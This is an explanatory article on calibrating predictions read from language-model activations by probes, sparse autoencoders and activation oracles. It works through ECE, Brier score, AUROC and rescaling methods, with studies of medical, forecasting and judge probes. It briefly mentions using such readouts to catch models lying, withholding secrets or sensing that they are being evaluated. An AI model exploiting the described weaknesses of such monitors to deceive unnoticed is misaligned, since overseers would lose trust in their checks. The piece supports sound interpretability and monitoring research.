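# When to trust a prediction read from a model's activations: calibrating probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

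## What does it mean for a reading of a model's activations to be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word. It does this through a long series of intermediate calculations, and anyone who has the model's weights can record the results. Researchers build tools that use these recordings to predict things that may not be clear from the model's text, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true, whether the model is lying, whether its answer is correct, or whether it is withholding a secret it learned in training. Some researchers want to catch deception, while others want a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong.

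Predictions read from a model's activations are sometimes wrong, so anyone acting on one needs to know how much to trust it. Some tools return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be one, some return a number on a different scale, and some return a sentence. A readout, meaning any such prediction, is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Even a perfectly calibrated readout can be useless, and it can also track something other than the concept it is named after.

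### How a readout produces a number

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vectors that come out of each layer are the model's activations. A model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector produces 200,000 numbers for every token it processes.

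The simplest readout is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. The language model itself stays fixed. To build a truth probe, one takes statements already known to be true or false, runs each through the model, records the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score

p = σ(w·h + b)

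comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The product w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If activations had only two entries, then h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.8) and b = 0 would give a total of 2.2 and a score of 0.90.

The score of 0.90 can't yet be read as a 90% probability, because fitting pulls the scores towards the labels of the training examples, and nothing in the formula ensures that they will match the labels of other statements. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can often separate its training set completely, which drives its scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not it does as well on new data.

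A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation h into a code, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder uses the code to approximate the activation, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. The code has far more entries than the activation, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, describes two ways to do this: penalizing the size of the entries, or keeping only the K largest and setting the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, called an SAE feature, and the matching entry of z is how strongly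 that feature is active.

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after training it. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they interpret a feature by finding the inputs on which it is most active, or by intervening on the model along the feature's direction. Suppose someone does this and labels feature 4,172 "deception". A value of 7.3 on that feature is a magnitude with no fixed upper limit. It corresponds to no frequency until somebody gathers labelled examples and counts how often deception is actually present when the value is near 7.3.

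An activation oracle is further still from a probability, since it returns words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. The prompt to the oracle holds the number of the layer, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own processing, the software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's activation r:

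r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and the factor ‖r‖ sets its length to that of r, so vectors of very different sizes end up on a common scale. Training used about a million examples, a mix of questions about system prompts, yes/no classification and predicting neighbouring tokens. It did not teach the oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues list among the method's limitations that the oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

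One can still get a number from an oracle by restricting its reply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, restricts the next token to one of those two words, and compares the scores the oracle gives them. It asks the question with the two words in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option came last. The resulting score needs the same checking as a probe's. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of getting such a number.

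### Calibration and its measures

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the usual definition: a predictor is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the predictions made at that level are correct, or P(correct | confidence = p) = p. They stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A system that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

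Suppose a truth probe scores 1,000 statements. It gives 600 of them a score of 0.9, and 420 of those (70%) are true. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.2, and 120 of those (30%) are true. Someone who reads the 0.9 as a probability would expect 60 of the 600 statements to be false, but 180 are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by their score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

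ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) · |observed frequency − average score|

With the two groups as bins, ECE is 0.6 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.16, where 0 is a perfect score.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each statement's score and its outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A true statement that scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and a false one adds 0.81. At a score of 0.2, a true statement adds 0.64 and a false one adds 0.04. The total over the thousand statements is 4.2 + 145.8 + 76.8 + 11.2 = 238, so the Brier score is 0.238.

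AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank statements. It is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with a tie counting as half. There are 540 × 460 = 248,400 such pairs. The true statement scores higher in 420 × 280 = 117,600 of them and ties in 109,200, which gives an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

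If we replace each score of 0.9 with 0.7 and each score of 0.2 with 0.3, the ECE falls to zero, although the probe is the same and the statements stay in the same order. Fitting such a replacement on labelled data is called post-hoc calibration. A second system could ignore the activations and always return 0.54, the overall share of true statements.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
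| Original scores, 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| Relabelled scores, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.54 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The constant 0.54 has as good an ECE as the relabelled probe and a much better one than the original probe, but it doesn't help you decide which statements to believe. This matters because people judge readouts by ECE alone. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) mentions the common rule of thumb that an ECE below 0.05 means good calibration. If you know a dataset's base rate, you can pass that test by predicting the base rate for every example.

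*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the more useful estimator has the worse ECE. Suppose a model is right half the time, and an estimator gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every incorrect one. Someone who trusts only the answers scored above 0.5 makes no mistakes. Yet this estimator has an ECE of 0.25, while one that always returns 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The paper proposes scoring an estimator by the value of the decisions it leads to, taking into account how harmful it is to trust a wrong answer.

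The Brier score works better than ECE here because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest score on average. In the table, the relabelled probe ranks first, the original second and the constant last. Relabelling lowered the original probe's Brier score by 0.028, which is the part of its error that came from scale. No relabelling can remove the remaining 0.210, because each group contains both true and false statements to which the probe gives the same score.

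Unlike ECE, AUROC does not measure calibration. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so a readout can rank well and still be badly overconfident. Papers therefore often report several measures together. For example, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC because weak predictors can have a low ECE.

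The probe in the example gives only two scores, so each gets its own bin. Real scores spread over the whole range, and a wide bin can hide miscalibration by averaging overconfident predictions with underconfident ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ECE estimates biased and sensitive to the choice of bins, and complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

A score can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular kinds of statements. Suppose that the 600 high-scoring statements are half geography, of which 90% are true, and half medicine, of which 50% are true. The relabelled score of 0.7 is exactly right for the mixture, but much too low for the geography and much too high for the medicine. If a hospital uses the probe on similar medical statements, about half of those scored 0.7 will be false, rather than the expected 30%, because the score was calibrated on the mixture.

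### What a good score is evidence for

Suppose the relabelled probe gives 0.7 to the statement that the Danube flows through Vienna. Someone might interpret this score in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence.

The most modest interpretation of the probe's score is that the statement about the Danube is true with a probability of about 0.7. Calibration on labelled data supports only this interpretation. It requires statements with known answers that the probe was not trained on and that resemble the ones it will be used on. If 70% of the statements with the same score are true, then 0.7 is a reasonable probability for the Danube statement too. Strictly, this is evidence about the group rather than the individual statement, as with any probability drawn from frequencies.

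A stronger claim is that the score tracks truth, as the name "truth probe" suggests. Ordinary labelled data cannot establish this. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a usable test set has to consist of well-settled factual claims, and that for such claims, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and with being what most Westerners believe. If the overlap is complete, a probe for popular belief gets the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC as a probe for truth. Distinguishing the two probes requires cases where truth and popular belief differ. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an example from their own earlier work, in which probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences.

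They also propose tests that go beyond accuracy. One is coherence, which requires a belief-like readout to assign compatible values to a statement and its negation, and the same value to two sentences that mean the same thing. This test needs no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a readout that gives a high probability to both "even" and "odd" is flawed. They argue that coherence is too weak to show that a readout is belief-like, because many properties other than truth also satisfy it (being believed by most Westerners is nearly as consistent as being true). Another test is uniformity, which requires a single decoding method to work across subjects, such as city locations and the sizes of numbers. A readout that passes this test is more likely to work in areas where nobody has the answers, which is where people most want one.

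The strongest claim is that the model uses the information the probe detects, so that it helps determine what the model writes. Even a perfectly accurate truth probe can't establish this. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe's success doesn't show how the model uses its activations. He cites an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

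In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of his map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the type of ink at the factory that printed it. He uses only the information about the streets to find his way, so on his account the map represents the streets and not the ink. He holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

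Probing by itself shows only that activations carry information about a variable. This is a low bar, because any mutual information above zero meets it. (Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another.) The invented truth probe meets it with 0.11 bits, out of the 0.995 bits of uncertainty about whether a statement is true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records "correlations are cheap" as a standing objection to probing.

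To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, one has to change it and watch the output. Steering means adding a direction v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation means removing a direction, for instance by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. (An oracle takes in its activations by the same arithmetic as steering, but as Torrielli and colleagues note, the addition happens inside the oracle and the model under study stays as it was. An oracle's answer is therefore no test of use.)

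In simple cases, it is clear how editing an activation should change a model's output. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are" rather than "is", and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that editing the activation from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. The expected change is harder to specify for truth, because a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both benefit from tracking the truth, but the same edit would change their outputs differently. Herrmann and Levinstein do count it as evidence that a model uses a supposed truth direction if swapping the direction for its opposite makes the model worse at classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark tested the directions they found in this way. But Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests across domains and tasks do not yet exist.

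A readout can also be wrong about the facts because it accurately reflects the model's internal state. If a model has learned a falsehood and acts on it, such a readout will label the falsehood "true". It will look miscalibrated when scored against the facts, even though it may be excellent at predicting what the model will go on to write. We therefore need to specify whether the label means that a statement is true or that the model treats it as true before asking whether a readout is calibrated.

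### Whose confidence?

The word "confidence" is similarly ambiguous. When a lie detector built from activations outputs 0.95, that number is the detector's confidence that the model is lying, not the model's confidence in anything. The two are especially easy to confuse when the reading comes from an oracle. If it replies that the model under study is "very certain" of its answer, it is describing that model's confidence, and the wording doesn't indicate how likely the description is to be correct.

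Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three forms of a model's own confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another.

A probe's confidence can be compared directly with the model's own confidence in one important case, when the probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Both are then estimates of the probability that the answer is correct. Subramani and colleagues build their confidence estimates this way. They give a classifier the activations that a model produces while writing an answer, and treat the classifier's probability of "correct" as the confidence in that answer.

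Sarfati and colleagues, two of whom work at the firm Eternis, did so with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model that Eternis trained to forecast news events. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the model's stated probability ranked right forecasts above wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were too high at the top of the range. Forecasts to which the model gave about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. The first gap is about the size of the one in the invented example. On these figures, the probe's advantage was entirely in calibration, since it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

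A probe could achieve much of this performance by detecting only whether the prompt seemed to contain an answer. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Probes that used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has an internal estimate of its reliability and states a higher one.

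The low ECE also depended on how the probe combined the activations of many tokens into one input. The researchers tried several methods. Probes that learned a weighted average over the tokens ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used how activations vary together across the text ranked forecasts about equally well, and their probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies. The researchers chose one of these for the comparison.

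## How is a probe's score turned into a probability, and how accurate is the result?

The forecasting probe needed no correction after training, which is unusual. A probe trained in the usual way tends to give scores far too close to 0 and 1, so they need rescaling on labelled examples before they can serve as probabilities.

### Why a fitted probe is overconfident

A logistic probe gets its weights by minimizing the log loss. For a single statement this is

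L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the probe's score and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A true statement that scores 0.90 adds 0.105 to the total, and one that scores 0.99 adds 0.01.

This loss has no sensible minimum when there are few examples and the activation vectors are long. If a training set has no more examples than an activation has entries, some choice of weights puts every example on the correct side, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss (barring coincidences, such as identical activations with different labels). Many probes are in this position. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trains on 800 examples whose activations have between 2,304 and 4,096 entries.

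Once the weights separate the training set, scaling up w and b always lowers the training loss. Doubling them doubles every total w·h + b, which moves every training score closer to its label without changing the ranking. A true statement with a total of 2.2 goes from a score of 0.90 to 0.988, and its loss falls from 0.105 to 0.012. Doubling increases the loss only on new statements that land on the wrong side. A false statement with a total of 2.2 has a loss of 2.3, which doubling raises to 4.4, but the training set contains no such statement, so training doesn't penalize the larger weights.

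The weights also fit chance details of individual training examples, so those examples lie further from the dividing line than new ones will. Training therefore sets the probe's scale using distances that are too large for new examples.

### Correcting the scale

One remedy acts during training. Regularization adds a penalty on the length of the weight vector, so that the probe minimizes

Σ L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

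and stops lengthening its weights when the gain in fit no longer pays for the penalty. Choosing λ takes labelled validation data. If λ is too small, the probe stays overconfident, and if it is too large, every score shrinks towards the base rate. The penalty also limits the weights and not the scores, so a short weight vector can still produce extreme totals when the activations themselves are large. The medical probes had such a penalty and were badly overconfident all the same.

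A researcher can also reduce the number of dimensions in the activations before training the probe. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses principal component analysis to keep only the 128 directions along which the activations vary most. With several hundred examples, a probe on 128 numbers can no longer fit every possible labelling of them.

Another option is to change the loss. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, train probes to predict whether a language model acting as a judge has picked the better of two responses. They drop the sigmoid, fit a linear regression to the labels 0 and 1 using the squared error of the Brier score, and clip the output to that range. An output of 1.5 for a correct verdict then counts as an error of 0.5, so lengthening the weights no longer keeps lowering the loss. For a judge built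 on Llama 70B, this cut the ECE on questions with a correct answer from 0.150 under the log loss to 0.037, but it made no real difference for GPT-OSS 20B (0.129 and 0.133). With 600 training examples instead of 4,000, Kale found that regression on the labels had a higher ECE than logistic regression in all three subject areas.

The other remedies leave the probe alone and correct its output. Platt scaling takes the probe's total s = w·h + b and passes it through a second small logistic model:

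p′ = σ(A·s + B)

Platt scaling fits A and B by minimizing the log loss on labelled examples that the probe didn't train on. The probe separates its own training set perfectly, so the best A there would again be infinite. An A below 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and B shifts them all up or down. With A = 0.3 and B = 0, the total of 4.4 that gave a score of 0.988 now gives 0.79. Because only two numbers need fitting, about a hundred labels can be enough. Platt scaling fails when its curve can't match the shape of the error. For instance, the forecasting model's written probabilities were nearly right below 0.5 and too high above it, and no single A and B can lower the upper half while leaving the lower half unchanged.

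Temperature scaling is the same formula with B fixed at zero and A written as 1/T:

p′ = σ(s/T)

Temperature scaling with a temperature T above 1 moves scores toward 0.5. It needs even less data than Platt scaling, but it can't correct a probe whose scores are all too high, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. It is best known as a correction to a language model's own outputs, where it divides every candidate token's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities.

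Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function m that minimizes Σ (y − m(s))² on held-out examples, where s is an example's score and y is its outcome, 0 or 1. The procedure sorts the examples by score and starts by setting m to each example's outcome. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next. Five statements whose outcomes, in order of rising score, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up with the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method will then give a probability of exactly 1 to every later statement that scores as high as the last two, which is overconfident because it is based on only two true statements. With thousands of labels, isotonic regression can fit an irregular curve, but with a hundred it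 mostly fits noise.

### What rescaling cannot repair

Platt and temperature scaling keep the scores in the same order if A is positive, so they don't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by giving the same probability to statements with different scores.

In the medical study, the probe scored the wrong answer to a question about p-values at 1.000 and the correct answer at 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249. The new scores may match the observed frequencies over many questions, but the wrong answer still scores higher. In another confident error, the probe scored the correct statement that a certain drug "is not likely to be the causative agent" at 0.000, apparently because of the "not".

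When the ranking is close to chance, any increasing mapping can at best return roughly the base rate for every statement, which would be calibrated but nearly useless. Rescaling can do little to improve the ranking itself. When Radharapu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the judges' own token probabilities on the JudgeBench test set, AUROC changed by less than 0.015 for each of seven judges and stayed between 0.42 and 0.60 for six of them.

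### The medical question-answering study

The medical study tested how changing one aspect of the input at a time affects a truth probe. It took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters read each question with a proposed answer and were asked whether the answer was medically correct. The probe read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model replied. It was trained on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested on the other 100 in all four styles.

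The probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook language and averaged 0.095 lower on the other registers. Clinical shorthand was the hardest register for all four models. Changing the medical specialty had a much smaller effect, with AUROC falling by 0.031 when probes were trained on seven specialties and tested on the other eight.

AUROC fell most when the probes were tested on a different collection of questions. It fell by 0.12 on medical questions from the MMLU benchmark and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, where the four probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60. The researchers rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA while keeping the answers word for word, which made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, they suspect that the drop came from the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written.

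Answer length may also explain some of the probe's apparent loss between corpora, judging by results in the paper's appendix. Claude tended to write correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones, so a classifier based only on word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten answers, compared with 0.52 on MedMCQA's original answers. The main corpus test used rewritten answers for MedQA but original ones for MedMCQA, although the paper argues that length doesn't affect its comparisons because the same procedure built every condition. When Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. When the researchers trained and tested the probe on MedQA's original answers, where length is almost no help in identifying the correct ones, its AUROC was 0.653 instead of 0.775, so there is still some signal without the length cue.

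The study measured calibration for the changes of register only. Four models and four registers make 16 conditions, and for each the researchers set aside about 100 examples to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression and another 100 to test them. The averages over the four models were:

| Register | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
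| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| All 16 conditions | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw scores are unusable as probabilities. Platt scaling removes most of the error, but isotonic regression removes less than a third. The paper attributes isotonic regression's weaker result to overfitting on so few examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook language and fell behind only in the other three registers, where the samples were the same size.

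The paper also notes that all but one of the 16 conditions stayed above an ECE of 0.05 after Platt scaling, and concludes that calibration is "necessary for deployment but not sufficient". Its test samples are too small to support that conclusion. With 100 examples spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only ten, so the observed frequency in a bin will differ from the true one by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10. The test therefore can't distinguish the Platt-scaled scores on textbook language from perfectly calibrated ones. The scores on the other registers are worse, but it is hard to tell by how much. The same bias inflates the raw figure. On the full 200 test examples per condition, the raw ECE averages about 0.29.

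A deployed probe also needs a cut-off score above which someone acts. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 on textbook language, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial language. Converted to the totals behind the scores, the cut-offs are roughly 0.6 for textbook, 3.5 for patient and −3.2 for colloquial language, so changing the register seems to have shifted all the totals together. Fitting B separately for each register could undo such a shift, but using a B fitted on textbook language would not.

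These cut-offs are less of a problem than they appear. The researchers chose each one on the same examples they scored, and when most scores are near 0 or 1, a wide range of cut-offs works almost equally well. Moving from the standard 0.5 to the best cut-off raised the accuracy for Llama-3-8B by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points. Even so, given these figures, a strict cut-off tuned on one kind of text can't be relied on for another.

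### Probes with better calibration

Sarfati and colleagues had far more data for their forecasting probe, with one forecast for each of about 52,000 training questions. They also kept the version of the probe with the lowest loss on a held-out tenth of the questions, which stops the weights from growing once growth no longer lowers that loss. Trained this way, the probe had an ECE of 0.044 without any correction to its raw scores, about half that of the model's written probability.

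On questions from unfamiliar sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the written probability, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for the written probability. On questions from Al Jazeera, the ECEs were 0.140 and 0.178. An ECE of 0.140 means that someone who reads the probe's scores as probabilities will be off by 14 percentage points on average.

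The researchers repeated the experiment with two models that had not been trained for forecasting, using about 12,000 forecasts from each. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for the model's written probabilities and 0.054 for the probe's. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.255 and 0.102.

These comparisons give the probe one advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled outcomes that could also have been used to rescale the written probability, but weren't. Sarfati and colleagues did rescale the written confidence in a test on competition mathematics, using isotonic regression. For a version of Qwen3-8B whose training had rewarded calibrated confidence, this gave an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe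 did better on both measures.

Radharapu and colleagues report similarly low errors for LLM judges. They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts, using the activation at the last token of a middle layer, and compared it with the judge's written confidence and with the share of ten repeated runs that agreed. On new examples from the same collection, whose questions have a correct answer, the probes for six judges had ECEs between 0.018 and 0.075, while the written confidences had ECEs between 0.074 and 0.213. The probes also had the lowest ECE for all six judges on JudgeBench, which wasn't in their training data.

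They lost on RewardBench, a second unfamiliar test. There the ECEs of the six probes ran from 0.067 to 0.190, while the written confidences had between 0.007 and 0.078. Radharapu and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the questions. The judges were right 86% of the time on average on RewardBench and 67% of the time on JudgeBench. A judge that always writes a high number will look well calibrated on easy questions, and a probe that learned from harder ones will be too cautious. The paper describes this caution as desirable where mistakes are costly. It may be, but it is miscalibration all the same, and it comes from a change in the base rate that the probe had no way of knowing about. (The same problem is much more severe when the target is rare, as with alarms for deception.)

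Probes trained with the log loss were better calibrated on RewardBench than those trained with the Brier score, for all three judges tested with both. For the Llama 70B judge, the ECE was 0.065 with the log loss and 0.120 with the Brier score. The log-loss probes were overconfident, which hurt them on other tests but suited RewardBench, where the judges were nearly always right. A low ECE on one test set therefore doesn't show that a method calibrates well, because its bias may just happen to match that set's difficulty.

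On JudgeBench, the probe for the Llama 8B judge had the lowest ECE of the four methods, 0.119, but its AUROC was 0.52. The judge was right 55% of the time, and the probe barely distinguished the judge's correct decisions from its incorrect ones. For the other judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. Much of the improvement in calibration comes from replacing written confidence scores that are too high with scores closer to the judge's overall accuracy, which can be done without activations.

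### Few labels, and linear against multilayer probes

In Kale's experiments, probes were better calibrated when they were trained on more labeled examples. Across five open models and three subject areas (factual recall, logic and mathematics), the average ECE of a linear probe that read activations from before the model answered fell from 0.30 with 25 training examples to 0.23 with 500. For a probe that read activations from after the answer, it fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

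With few labels, a more flexible probe is less well calibrated. Kale compared logistic regression with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, using 600 training examples per subject area. The logistic probes had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.104 and 0.275, depending on the subject and on whether they read the activations before or after the answer. The multilayer probes had ECEs between 0.331 and 0.481.

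The gap is so large that it probably reflects how these networks were trained. If a probe outputs only 0 or 1, its ECE equals its error rate, so confident guessing would produce a value of about 0.48. The medical study trained its multilayer probe with a weight penalty and early stopping, and that probe ranked answers slightly better than the linear one, by 0.037 AUROC. The forecasting probe that Sarfati and colleagues preferred also has many more parameters than a linear probe, and with tens of thousands of examples it was the best calibrated of those they tried. The lesson from Kale's comparison is therefore that a probe can be too flexible for the number of labels it is trained on.

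Kale also found that a probe can be better calibrated when it is trained on another probe's scores instead of the labels. The first probe is trained on activations from after the answer. Its scores then become the targets for a linear regression with a weight penalty, trained on activations from before the answer. On factual questions, this regression had an ECE of 0.121, compared with 0.220 for the same regression trained directly on right-or-wrong labels. This is probably because a regression with a target of 0.7 is penalized for predicting 1. Kale reports that the method works with as few as 25 examples, but the first probe had already been trained on the full labelled set, so the method as a whole needs more labels than that.

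### Do models know more than they write?

Kale compares probes with written confidence and concludes that activations hold much richer information about correctness than the models' written confidence does. Across the five open models, the best probe lowered the ECE by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions, and by 0.01 to 0.06 on mathematics. The study could test the closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on written confidence. For confidence stated after answering, GPT-5.4 had ECEs of 0.19 on facts, 0.29 on logic and 0.32 on mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.08, 0.27 and 0.11.

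A difference in ECE is weak evidence for this conclusion. The probe is trained on labels and the written confidence isn't, so the probe can have a lower ECE just by learning how often the model is right. AUROC is the better test because rescaling can't improve it. Kale's study found that probes improved AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15. Sarfati and colleagues found a gain of 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, after removing cases in which the model's reasoning had already given a probability. The corresponding gain for GLM-4.7-Flash was 0.055, which could have been chance, and there was no gain for the forecasting model. So some models' activations do contain information about their errors that their written confidence leaves out, but much of the published gap in ECE comes from how the scores are scaled.

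A model's confidence can also be measured from its token probabilities instead of from what it writes. The medical study compared its probe with the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This measure uses the same prompt as the probe and requires no training. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.05 and 0.04 for the two smaller models, and the difference was at most 0.01 for the two larger ones. Across registers, AUROC fell by 0.063 for the token-based measure and by 0.095 for the probe.

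### Does the probe beat cheaper signals?

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, make this comparison more carefully than most, using a probe that predicts something other than correctness. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail can't affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, but the problem also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly whether the floor measures 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gives to the correct answer falls by almost two thirds between the two.

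The researchers call a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer drops by at least 0.5 (a factor of about 1.65 in probability) from the base version to any other version. Half of the 140 families were sensitive for Qwen. The researchers used a linear probe to predict which ones from activations at the end of the prompt, testing each family with a probe trained on all the others.

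The probe had an AUROC of 0.760. The main baseline was the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Mishra and colleagues fitted a classifier to the entropy using the same labels, and it reached 0.727. They resampled the families with replacement 10,000 times, scored both predictors on each sample, and found no clear difference between them. The Brier scores were 0.204 for the probe and 0.214 for the entropy, both only modestly better than the 0.25 from always predicting the base rate. The gap between the two is small compared with how far both are from a perfect score of 0. The probe's AUROC is also the highest from any of the model's 28 layers, and choosing the best layer tends to overstate performance.

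The probe clearly outperformed the text-based signals. A classifier trained on the words of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.651, one trained on the model's written reasoning reached 0.599, and another language model used as a judge did no better than chance. On 15 families built after training, a frozen probe from a different layer reached 0.820 overall, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail. The model is sensitive to some types more often than others, so a probe can raise its overall AUROC just by recognizing the type.

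Entropy's good performance here depended on fitting. In the medical study, which used raw entropy, it scored 0.13 to 0.31 AUROC below the probe and, for one model, below chance. A probe may beat an untrained baseline only because it was trained on labels, so a fair test gives both methods the same labels. In a hallucination study discussed later, output confidence does better than the probes.

### Scoring the decisions instead

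Several of the probes above have a fairly low ECE but little ability to separate correct cases from incorrect ones, like the predictor that always returned 0.54. Subramani and colleagues' ACUTE protocol addresses this with a utility metric that scores an estimator by the decisions it leads to.

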